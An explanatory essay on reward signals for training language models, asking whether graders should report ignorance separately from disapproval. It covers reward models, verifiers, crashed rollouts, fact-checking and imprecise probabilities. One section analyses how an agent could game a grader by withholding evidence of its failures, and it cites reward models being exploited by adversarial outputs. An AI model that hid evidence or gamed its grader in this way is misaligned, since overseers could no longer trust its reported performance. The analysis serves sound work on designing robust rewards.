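# Should a reward model report ignorance separately from disapproval?

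## What does a reward signal report, and when has it nothing to report?

A reward signal is a numerical score for the quality of an AI system's output. Developers of large language models use these scores late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, whether a short text answer or a long sequence of actions on a computer.

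The score is nearly always a single number, or scalar reward. A low number may mean disapproval, where the grader examined the output and found evidence that it is bad. But it may also mean that the grader lacked the evidence to judge, because the test machine crashed, the answer broke off halfway, or no document mentions the claim in question. In those cases the accurate result would be an unknown verdict, written ⊥, which means that the evidence does not settle whether the output is good or bad. Whether a reward model, or any other grader, should output ⊥ separately from a low score, or whether one number is good enough, depends on how graders arrive at the number and what developers do with it.

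### Where the number comes from

Graders come in two main types. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model of human preferences, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a rule or a program (Wolfe, *GRPO++*).

A reward model is itself a learned model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, assigns a score r to each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then links scores to choices:

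P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted choices, so a zero from a reward model has no fixed meaning. It does not mean "neutral", let alone "unknown". The model also outputs a score for any text, however little the training comparisons resembled it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, criticizes the standard approach for producing point predictions and neglecting the uncertainty that comes from training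 on a finite sample of a very large domain.

A verifier, by contrast, is a program or model that checks an output against tests, rules or a reference answer. For mathematics it may compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it may run a set of tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reward as 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer therefore scores 0, but so does a missing answer or a correct answer in a notation that the matching program cannot parse. Wolfe notes that simple string matching is not always sufficient, and some teams instead use a language model to recognise equivalent answers. A verifier's zero thus has a fixed meaning, "did not pass", which is broader than "is wrong".

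### What the number is for

The simplest use of a reward is best-of-n selection. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of how this procedure goes wrong, describes the selection as choosing the index i that maximises r(x, yᵢ), where x is the prompt and yᵢ is the i-th answer. The procedure doesn't change the policy, and the scores matter only in determining which answer ranks first.

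Rewards can also change the policy itself. A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each rollout then gets an advantage, a measure of how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

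Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight rollouts pass a verifier, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six gets about −0.58. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. Advantages are computed only from rewards, so a zero caused by a crashed server has the same effect on the policy as a zero for a wrong answer.

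### Situations in which the grader has no evidence

A reward model has little basis for scoring an output that looks unlike its training data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to search for such outputs and found that even large reward models, such as Nemotron 340B, give high rewards to answers that are unfamiliar and poor. A reward model's ignorance can therefore show up as a very high score rather than a low or middling one.

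With agents that operate computers, the problem is often simply that the machine breaks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early training rollouts for a coding agent, in which roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the policy. Before repairs, timeouts from overloaded disks had spoiled 6–7% of all rollouts, and bugs in the team's framework had corrupted the verifier's output on 6–7% of samples, in effect flipping the reward. The team had at first blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it. Evaluation has the same problem. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, reports that infrastructure errors account for roughly 27% of the original trials.

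If nobody intervenes, a crash usually scores 0. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, points out that under a binary reward the learning algorithm cannot distinguish a crash caused by the server from a genuine failure. Its training system therefore drops a rollout whenever the server marks the fault as server-side. *ClawGym II* (2026) likewise discards rollouts with explicit sandbox failures. This practice, called masking, excludes the affected rollout from the training update.

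Timeouts tend to get harsher treatment, since the policy may have caused them. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) masks temporary infrastructure errors but gives zero for timeouts, unreadable output and running out of memory. On tasks that involve repairing real software, *Explore More, Drift Less* gives −0.2 for a crash, a timeout, a missing patch or a patch that does not apply, and 0 for a patch that runs but fails its tests. An attempt that left nothing to test thus scores worse than one that the tests showed to be wrong. There may be good reasons for this, such as encouraging the agent to submit something, but the reward does not track the strength of the evidence against the output. Running out of time does not imply failure either. *Benchmarks as Software* graded the state the agent had left when time ran out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed.

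Truncated text answers raise the same issue. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source training system, initially penalises any answer cut off at the length limit, but warns that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking those answers made training markedly more stable and improved performance, though the final system also includes a graduated penalty for length. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a correct final answer earns +1, an incorrect one −1, and a response in which the verifier finds no final answer −2, so an unfinished answer can score lower than a wrong one.

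Fact-checking shows how common missing evidence can be. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts the checkable claims from a long answer and compares each with web search results. Human annotators checked 320 such claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, mostly because the search results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported", in which only one claim in sixteen had evidence against it.

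This may do limited harm in a metric, but the metric later became a training reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reward a policy partly by F / (T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T the total. A claim that no page mentions lowers this fraction by the same amount as one that the pages contradict. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, so an answer whose claims the documents never mention gets the full reward, while the fraction would give it zero.

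Fact-checkers that output words instead of numbers also disagree about how to label a claim when evidence is missing. The instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) require the verdict "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't address the claim, on the grounds that a naive judge conflates the two. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a claim counts as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to support it.

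Sometimes the evidence exists but the judge cannot see it. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) covers tasks that run across several devices, where a verifier observes only part of what happened. A payment that still shows as pending has not yet succeeded, but it has not necessarily failed. There seems to be no standard reward value for this case. The verifier uses labels instead, including PASS, FAIL and ORACLE_UNCERTAIN, with separate labels for a blocked device or environment. Anyone converting these labels to a binary reward would have to decide whether the pending payment is a 0 or a 1.

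The judge can also malfunction. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a language model fills in a checklist about each output, and if the checklist is malformed, the policy receives zero even though the judge made the error. However, for most individual criteria, the judge may answer "NA", and the calculation then leaves those answers out of the average.

### Four states behind one number

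Suppose a reward model gives two answers equal scores, which implies a 50% chance that people would prefer the first. Raters may have seen many answers like these and found both of them bad, which is disapproval. They may have had little preference between them, which is indifference. Half of them may have strongly preferred one answer and half the other, which is disagreement. Or the reward model may never have encountered anything similar, which is ignorance. The predicted probability is 50% in all four cases, but they call for different responses. Disapproval is a reason to steer the policy away from both answers, and indifference is a reason to leave the policy as it is. Ignorance is a reason to collect more evidence. Disagreement is a reason to decide whose preferences should count rather than to collect more evidence, at least if the raters have already made their views clear.

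Statisticians use two terms to distinguish ignorance from disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, so more evidence could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation, such as differences among raters, and more evidence of the same kind does not remove it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because it changes the problem. For example, recording raters' expertise may show that a divided group consists of experts who agree with one another and novices who agree with one another.

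Can anyone tell the two apart in practice? Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried this with a language model as judge. The method splits the total uncertainty about the next rater's label into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

Here p is the true but unknown distribution of labels among the raters, m is the best current estimate of p, y is one further label, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among raters. I(y; p) is how much we expect to learn about p from one more label, so it measures ignorance. A judge that correctly predicts an even split among raters has made no error.

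Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge had to infer each die's bias from a written description, and the descriptions varied in quality. As rolls came in, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of disagreement stayed at 0.85–0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. The judge's own stated confidence was no help, averaging 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die and 14.8 when it was good enough to make the judge's predictions nearly perfect.

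Lail then studied real human disagreement, using 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 annotators. Sending experts the items with the most estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, against 8.2 for the items with the most total uncertainty. Separating ignorance from disagreement therefore helped substantially. However, simply choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, so only the dice results support using the full method.

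Indifference is easy to lose even earlier, when developers collect the comparisons. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude, which makes even a rater with no preference pick a side. A set of such picks can look just like disagreement. A middle option doesn't let raters express ignorance, either. Some process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, use the labels −1, 0 and +1 for incorrect, neutral and correct, but "neutral" is still a judgment about the step. More expressive notations include credal sets (sets of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open) and belief functions, which can assign weight to "good or bad, undetermined".

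### The grader's ignorance and the model's own

There is one more distinction to draw, because a good deal of research on "teaching models to say they don't know" concerns something else. The policy can be ignorant while the grader knows the answer perfectly well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewards it by

R = c − (q − c)²

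where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A correct answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with confidence 0.9 but only −0.01 with confidence 0.1. For any given answer, the model does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. All of this presupposes a grader that can supply c. If the grader cannot tell whether the answer is correct, there is no value to put into the formula, however well the model judges its own chances.

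The converse confusion arises when the policy answers "I do not know" and the grader must score that answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives it the full reward of 1 because it contradicts no document, and relies on a separate penalty for drifting from the original model to keep the policy answering where it can. In the reward that Chen and colleagues use, an answer with no factual claims has F = 0 and T = 0, so the precision term and a further term for detail are both zero, as they are for an answer in which every claim lacks support. Neither reward reflects uncertainty about what the policy did. An unknown verdict from the grader would describe the evidence on an output, and could apply even to an answer that the policy gave with complete confidence.

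## When is missing evidence itself evidence of failure?

A grader returns an unknown verdict when it finds no evidence that settles whether an output is good, but the lack of evidence can itself count against the output, sometimes strongly. If a student claims to have passed an exam but is not on the official list of passes, most people would reject the claim. Whether missing evidence counts against an output depends on how likely the grader would be to find that evidence if the output were good.

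### How much a silent check reveals

Suppose a check on an output can come back silent, meaning that it turns up no evidence either way. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the effect:

P(good | silence) / P(bad | silence) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(silence | good) / P(silence | bad)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of silence. Silence is informative exactly when its probability depends on the output's quality. If good and bad outputs are met with silence equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If good outputs are met with silence less often than bad ones, the ratio is below 1 and silence counts against the output.

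Take a check that confirms a good output with probability d and never confirms a bad one. A bad output always meets with silence, and a good one does so with probability 1 − d. Starting from a prior probability p that the output is good, silence leaves

P(good | silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 0.5 this becomes (1 − d)/(2 − d). If d is 0.9, the probability falls to 0.09, so the output is very probably bad. If d is 0.1, it falls only to 0.47, so the check provides almost no information.

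How often the model is right also matters. If 95% of its claims are true and a search finds support for 70% of the true ones and none of the false ones, a claim with no support still has an 85% chance of being true. The missing support makes the claim less likely to be true, but a reward that treats such claims as false will usually be wrong.

Weak checks can add up. If twenty-two independent checks with d = 0.1 all find nothing, that is about as strong evidence of failure as one check with d = 0.9 finding nothing. Twenty-two rewordings of a query to the same search engine are not independent, because none of them can find a document that is missing from the index.

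In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober applies this reasoning to the failure to find fossils of forms intermediate between two species. If the species share an ancestor, such forms once existed and someone might have found a fossil of one. The failure to find one therefore counts against common ancestry, but only slightly, because so few organisms leave fossils that anyone finds. Another of Sober's examples is a fishing net with holes so large that small fish always escape. Such a net would catch no small fish whether or not the lake had any, so catching none is no evidence about whether small fish live there.

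### Can the grader ignore the reason for the silence?

Statisticians face the same question whenever a dataset has gaps. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section, calls data missing completely at random when every value has the same chance of being missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) defines a weaker condition, missing at random, in which the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value once the observed data are taken into account. If the chance still depends on the missing value, the data are missing not at random.

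For a grader, the missing value is the quality of the output. Suppose a check returns no result more often for claims about villages than for claims about capital cities, but equally often for true and false claims about villages. Once the grader takes the type of place into account, quality is missing at random. It is not missing at random if the check can only confirm good outputs, because bad outputs then never get a result.

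Rubin showed that a Bayesian analysis can ignore the process that causes data to be missing if the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are "distinct" from the ones under study, which roughly means that learning about one set reveals nothing about the other. Seaman, Galati and colleagues complain in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that statisticians have used the term inconsistently, causing confusion about when they can ignore that process.

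For the encyclopedia project *LLMpedia*, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles from memory, starting from one subject and following links outwards. The project compared claims from a sample of these articles with Wikipedia. Two links from the start, Wikipedia supported 84.6% of the claims, contradicted 1.1% and left 14.4% undecided. Six links away, where the subjects were more obscure, it supported 56%, contradicted 1% and left 43% undecided. *LLMpedia* concludes that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation could not check what the model knew.

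That may be right, but the percentages do not establish it. If the check finds evidence on true and false claims equally often, then about 98% of the claims at six links are true, including 98% of the undecided ones. But if it finds support for 70% of true claims and a contradiction for only 5% of false ones, then a fifth of all the claims are false, and so are 44% of the undecided ones. Such a gap is plausible because reference works seldom list the schools that an obscure engineer did *not* attend. Both cases produce the same verdicts, with 56% of claims supported, 1% contradicted and 43% undecided. More verdicts would therefore not tell us which case is true. We would need to know how often the check finds evidence on true claims and on false ones.

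Companies that learn from user behaviour have a similar problem. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on actions such as copying an answer. Users presumably like the answers they copy, but they may also like answers they don't copy. People often copy satisfying answers in a question-and-answer setting but rarely copy anything in open conversation, so an uncopied answer is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction in question answering than in conversation.

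The researchers assume that a user copies an answer when two hidden conditions both hold, that the user likes the answer and is disposed to act. One small network estimates the probability of liking and another the probability of acting. If the answer isn't copied, the formula above gives the probability that the user liked it anyway, apart from a small smoothing term, with the probability of acting in place of d. The reward model then learns from the answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in those proportions.

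Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased, and report more accurate reward models in experiments on three preference datasets. But the proof assumes that the estimated proportions are correct, which the copying data alone can't guarantee. If 10% of users copy an answer, that could mean it pleased everyone but few people copy, or that it pleased only those 10% and every satisfied user copies. The experiments also relied on simulated behaviour, since the datasets contained explicit ratings that the researchers hid according to a rule of their own.

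### When the records are complete

Databases often use the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the records as false. Under the open-world assumption, it remains unknown. The closed-world assumption works for an airline's passenger list because anyone not on the list is not booked on the flight. Most events are never reported in newspapers, so an event missing from a newspaper archive may still have happened. In the terms used above, a complete record is a check with d = 1, so a missing entry reduces the probability to zero.

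*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for concluding "no" from missing evidence. The evidence must be complete for whatever it covers, and it must cover everything the question asks about. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A complete index of all the titles justifies a "no" if the phrase does not appear. The top 20 results of a keyword search don't justify one because they may omit matching titles, and a complete index of the main track doesn't because it leaves out the other tracks.

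To test whether language models make this distinction, the researchers built 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and list the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". Only the coverage of the evidence differs, so the right answer is "no" in one example and "unknown" in the other. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets one example right in each pair, but it scores zero on the stricter measure, which counts only pairs with two right answers.

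The researchers tested three fairly small models, first with a plain question and then with the rule and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model and prompt | "No" when the answer is unknown | "Unknown" when the answer is no | Both answers in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
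| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

With the plain prompt, all three models gave a definite answer to an open question more often than they answered "unknown" to a settled one. The rule and the reasoning helped a good deal, but other prompts mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. For example, telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%.

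The models did worst when only the type of source indicated that the evidence was partial. On these examples, they correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time under the main prompts, and Gemma never did so without step-by-step reasoning. This is a concern for anyone building a fact-checker, because search results are partial in the same way and are seldom labeled as partial. When the models had to describe what the evidence covered before answering, their first error was most often in that description.

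The pattern held on real documents. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku gave the right answer for every complete list of conference papers and for 98.1% of the lists that were complete for only part of the question, but it recognised only 27.8% of the partial lists as insufficient. Larger models may well do better, but graders often use small models to save money, and *LLMpedia* used GPT-4.1-nano.

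### Two rules for fact-checkers

*LLMpedia* never treats missing evidence as refutation, whereas *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* does so after a thorough search. The judge in *LLMpedia* may disregard its instructions, so a program searches its explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes those verdicts to "insufficient". This affected 2.3% of the claims the judge had initially marked as refuted. Even so, a human expert who reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones but only 82% of the "refuted" ones.

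The other study presents ProClaim, a system that puts the burden of proof on the claim. The researchers compare this to hypothesis testing, where a scientist keeps the null hypothesis until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They stress that "refute" means a lack of grounds for accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. The label "uncertain" is only for claims with relevant evidence that is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting.

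Each rule makes some sense given how its system searches. *LLMpedia* looks up evidence using only the name of the article's subject, and on the open web it reads at most three pages. This search will miss many true details, so d is low and missing evidence is only weak evidence of failure. ProClaim searches the scientific literature for the specific claim, uses the results to choose its next search, and has a separate judge estimate whether the evidence is sufficient. Its d should therefore be higher, although it stops after at most four rounds even if the judge still rates the evidence as insufficient.

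ProClaim's rule does badly with a shallow search. In ProClaim's tests, a language model judged 406 claims from molecular biology, each with one abstract that an expert had chosen as a reference, and matched the experts' labels 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from a simple search instead, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both cases the model answered "refute" too often, because it treated a lack of support in so few abstracts as a refutation. ProClaim's full system reached 80% and 78% on the two sets that made up these claims.

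Those scores do not measure how the rule treats claims that nobody has studied. All 718 claims in the full dataset come from expert databases and are labeled "support" or "refute", so "unknown" is never the right answer. A true but untested hypothesis would probably be labeled "refute". That may be harmless for a curator deciding what to add to a database, since the hypothesis stays out either way, but using the same label in a training reward would teach a policy that the hypothesis was a mistake.

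### When the party being judged controls the silence

In the cases so far, evidence was missing because none existed or because the search didn't find it. Sometimes, though, the party being judged decides whether the judge sees any evidence, and this is the best argument for treating unknown as bad.

The argument comes from economics. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it or say nothing. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, proof is free, nobody can forge it, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

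If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 0.5. Sellers with a quality above 0.5 would then do better by proving it. That leaves only products between 0 and 0.5 unproven, so buyers will pay just 0.25 for them. Now every seller above 0.25 has a reason to prove quality, which lowers the price of an unproven product to 0.125, and so on. The process ends when only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof. Buyers are then right to assume the worst about a silent seller, and Milgrom concludes that they expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

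The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that can choose whether to run tests and save the results, or a model that can choose whether to cite a source. Suppose the grader gives 1 for work that passes, 0 for work that fails and 0.5 for work it cannot judge. An attempt with less than an even chance of passing then scores higher, on average, if the agent leaves nothing to check. The agent does not need to plan this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score higher. Any positive reward for work the grader cannot judge means that hiding evidence raises the average score for some range of poor work, whereas a reward of zero removes that advantage.

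A generous reward for missing evidence also encourages agents to take risks. Suppose a grader scores any work it can check at its measured quality and gives 0.24 when evidence is missing. An agent that reliably produces work of quality 0.3 scores 0.3. An agent that produces work of quality 0 half the time and 0.6 the other half has the same average quality, but it can hide its failures and average (0.24 + 0.6)/2 = 0.42.

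This argument is strong because it doesn't require unverified work to be bad. A grader might believe that most of a model's uncited claims are true and still give no reward for them, because the model could have cited its sources and will only learn to do so if citing earns reward. ProClaim's burden of proof would be reasonable for a model that can cite its sources but must be trained to do so.

The argument does, however, assume that the party has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considers what happens if it may have none to show and the judge cannot tell. Let u be the probability that a seller has no proof, whatever the quality of the product. Sellers with proof will show it only if their quality exceeds the price of silence, t. Buyers, meanwhile, will pay the average quality of everyone who is silent, which includes the sellers without proof (average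 0.5) and those who are hiding a quality below t (average t/2). The price is stable when

t = [u × 0.5 + (1 − u) × t × (t/2)] / [u + (1 − u) × t]

which gives t = √u / (1 + √u). If every seller has proof, u is 0 and the price of silence is 0, as Grossman and Milgrom found. But if just 1% of sellers have no proof, it rises to 0.09, and if 10% have none, it rises to 0.24. In the 10% case, almost a third of the silent sellers have nothing to hide. A judge who assumes the worst undervalues their products by 0.5 on average. A judge who pays 0.24 still undervalues them, and overpays the sellers who are hiding something.

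Language models are often in Dye's position. In *LLMpedia*, GPT-5-mini wrote about the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonial rule in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia contradicted fewer than 3% of its claims on each topic, but could not settle about 11% of the claims on the first and 23% on the second. Penalizing unsettled claims can teach a model to cite sources, but only when those sources exist. If unsettled claims earned no reward, the model would lose about twice as much reward on the Dutch topic, largely because of what Wikipedia's editors have chosen to write about.

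A grader can do better than applying the same penalty whenever evidence is missing if it finds out why the evidence is missing. It should be sceptical of an agent that was told to save its test results and didn't, but not of one whose results were lost in a server crash. However, if crashes count as an excuse, an agent that can cause one has a new way to hide its failures.

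## How can ignorance be written down apart from disapproval?

Suppose a grader has looked into why an output has no ratings and found an innocent reason, such as a queue that broke down before anyone saw the output. The silence then says nothing about quality, and the grader needs a notation for reporting that. Philosophers and statisticians have developed several, mostly long before anyone trained a reward model. We can compare them on the same four outputs:

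- a split output, which 50 of 100 raters approve
- a rejected output, which none of 100 raters approve
- a barely rated output, which neither of its 2 raters approves
- an unrated output

Suppose, for simplicity, that the raters are a random sample of the people whose approval matters, and that approval earns a reward of 1 and disapproval 0. The expected reward is then the probability that the next rater approves.

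### A single probability

The obvious estimate is the share of approvals, k/N, where k is the number of approvals and N the number of ratings. This gives 0.5 for the split output and 0 for both the rejected and the barely rated one, so two disapprovals count for as much as a hundred. For the unrated output it gives 0/0, which has no value. Laplace's rule of succession avoids both problems by adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval:

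P(approve) = (k + 1) / (N + 2)

The split output now gets 0.50, the rejected one 0.01, the barely rated one 0.25 and the unrated one 0.50. The rule distinguishes a hundred disapprovals from two, but it gives the same number to an output that divides its raters and an output that nobody has rated. Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that the standard rules of this kind all give 1/2 for an even split, whether it comes from 1,000 observations or from none. A rule that treats approval and disapproval alike gives them equal probability whenever their counts are equal.

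The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this as the difference between the balance of evidence and its weight. Balance is which way the evidence points, and weight is how much evidence there is. A single probability represents only the balance.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that the weight of evidence shows in how much the probability changes. One more approval moves the unrated output from 0.50 to 0.67, but the split output only from 0.500 to 0.505. This works for a forecaster who remembers the ratings, but if a reward model outputs only the number 0.5, its users can't tell which of these changes the next rating should cause.

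### A distribution over probabilities

A natural remedy is to report how plausible each possible approval rate is. Let θ be the share of all potential raters who would approve. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), gives each value of θ a density proportional to

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it makes every approval rate equally plausible. Each approval adds 1 to the first parameter and each disapproval adds 1 to the second, so k approvals in N ratings give Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1). The mean of this distribution is Laplace's estimate, but its spread depends on the number of ratings.

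| Output | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Beta(51, 51) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Rejected | Beta(1, 101) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Barely rated | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Unrated | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

All four outputs now have different reports, but this requires storing two numbers instead of one. For many purposes, the two numbers may be all a developer needs.

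The main objection to the flat starting point is that a uniform distribution stops being uniform if we describe the same quantity in a different way (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*). For example, the chance that two independent raters both approve is θ². If θ is uniform, there is a 50% chance that θ² is below 0.25, so someone who claims to know nothing about θ has a definite opinion about θ². Someone who started with a uniform distribution over θ² instead would expect an approval rate of 0.67 for the unrated output, not 0.50.

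The flat distribution also includes an assumption about how much raters disagree. Even for the unrated output, Lail's formula for language-model judges gives 0.72 bits of expected disagreement and 0.28 bits of ignorance.

The choice of starting distribution matters most when there are few ratings. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, lowers the mean for the barely rated output from 0.25 to 0.17 but leaves the split output at 0.50. A developer with a long record of similar outputs can make this choice much less arbitrary. If raters approved 80% of them, a distribution centred on 0.8 is a better starting point than a flat one.

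That solution works less well for an output unlike anything in the record. The encyclopedia quotes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It's hard to see which past cases should determine how likely the next item is to be toothpaste, and a reward model may have a similar problem with a very unusual output.

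### A set of distributions

If several starting points are reasonable, a grader could keep all of them as a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this approach in the 1970s, and Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed it into a general theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule.

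Given a credal set C and a reward r, the lower and upper expected rewards are the smallest and largest expectations in the set:

lower E[r] = min over P in C of E_P[r]

upper E[r] = max over P in C of E_P[r]

With rewards of 0 and 1, these are the lowest and highest probabilities of approval that any member of the committee would give.

The difficulty is deciding which distributions to include. Including every possible distribution is too cautious, because some start so concentrated around one value that a hundred ratings would barely shift them. The interval would stay at [0, 1] however much evidence came in, which Bernard describes as never learning anything.

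Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model of 1996 solves this by giving all the members equally strong initial opinions. (The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.) For approval and disapproval, the committee starts with every distribution of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t can be anything between 0 and 1 and s is fixed. After k approvals in N ratings, a member expects an approval rate of (k + st)/(N + s). Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the interval

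[k / (N + s), (k + s) / (N + s)]

The formula in effect adds s unseen ratings to the observed ones. The lower end is the share of approvals if all the unseen ratings are disapprovals, and the upper end is the share if they are all approvals. With s = 2, the split output gets about [0.49, 0.51], the rejected output [0, 0.02], the barely rated output [0, 0.5] and the unrated output [0, 1].

Disapproval and ignorance now have separate effects. More disapprovals push the interval towards zero, while its width, 2/(N + 2), depends only on the number of ratings, N. A low score based on many ratings has a low upper end, whereas an unrated output has a low lower end and a high upper end.

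The value of s is a matter of judgment. It equals the number of ratings needed to halve the interval's initial width, and Bernard gives 1 and 2 as the suggested values. With s = 1, the barely rated output would get [0, 0.33]. One advantage of s = 2 is that the committee includes the flat Beta(1, 1), so Laplace's estimate always lies inside the interval.

The narrow interval [0.49, 0.51] means only that the members agree closely about the *expected* reward. It is not a confidence interval for the approval rate. Even a hundred ratings leave considerable sampling error, which is why the corresponding Beta distribution had a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.60. A developer who also wants to know how far the true approval rate might be from the expected reward needs the full distributions.

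### What the interval means to someone placing bets

Walley interpreted the two ends of the interval as prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next rater approves of an output and nothing otherwise. In the standard betting theory of probability, someone who gives approval a probability of 0.5 regards 0.5 as the ticket's fair price and will buy it for anything less or sell it for anything more. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that imprecise probability replaces the fair price with the highest price the person would pay and the lowest price at which they would sell.

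For the split output, Walley's bettor would pay up to 0.49 for the ticket or sell it for at least 0.51. For the barely rated output, the bettor wouldn't pay anything for the ticket but would sell it for 0.5. For the unrated output, the buying price is 0 and the selling price is 1, so no worthwhile bet is possible either way.

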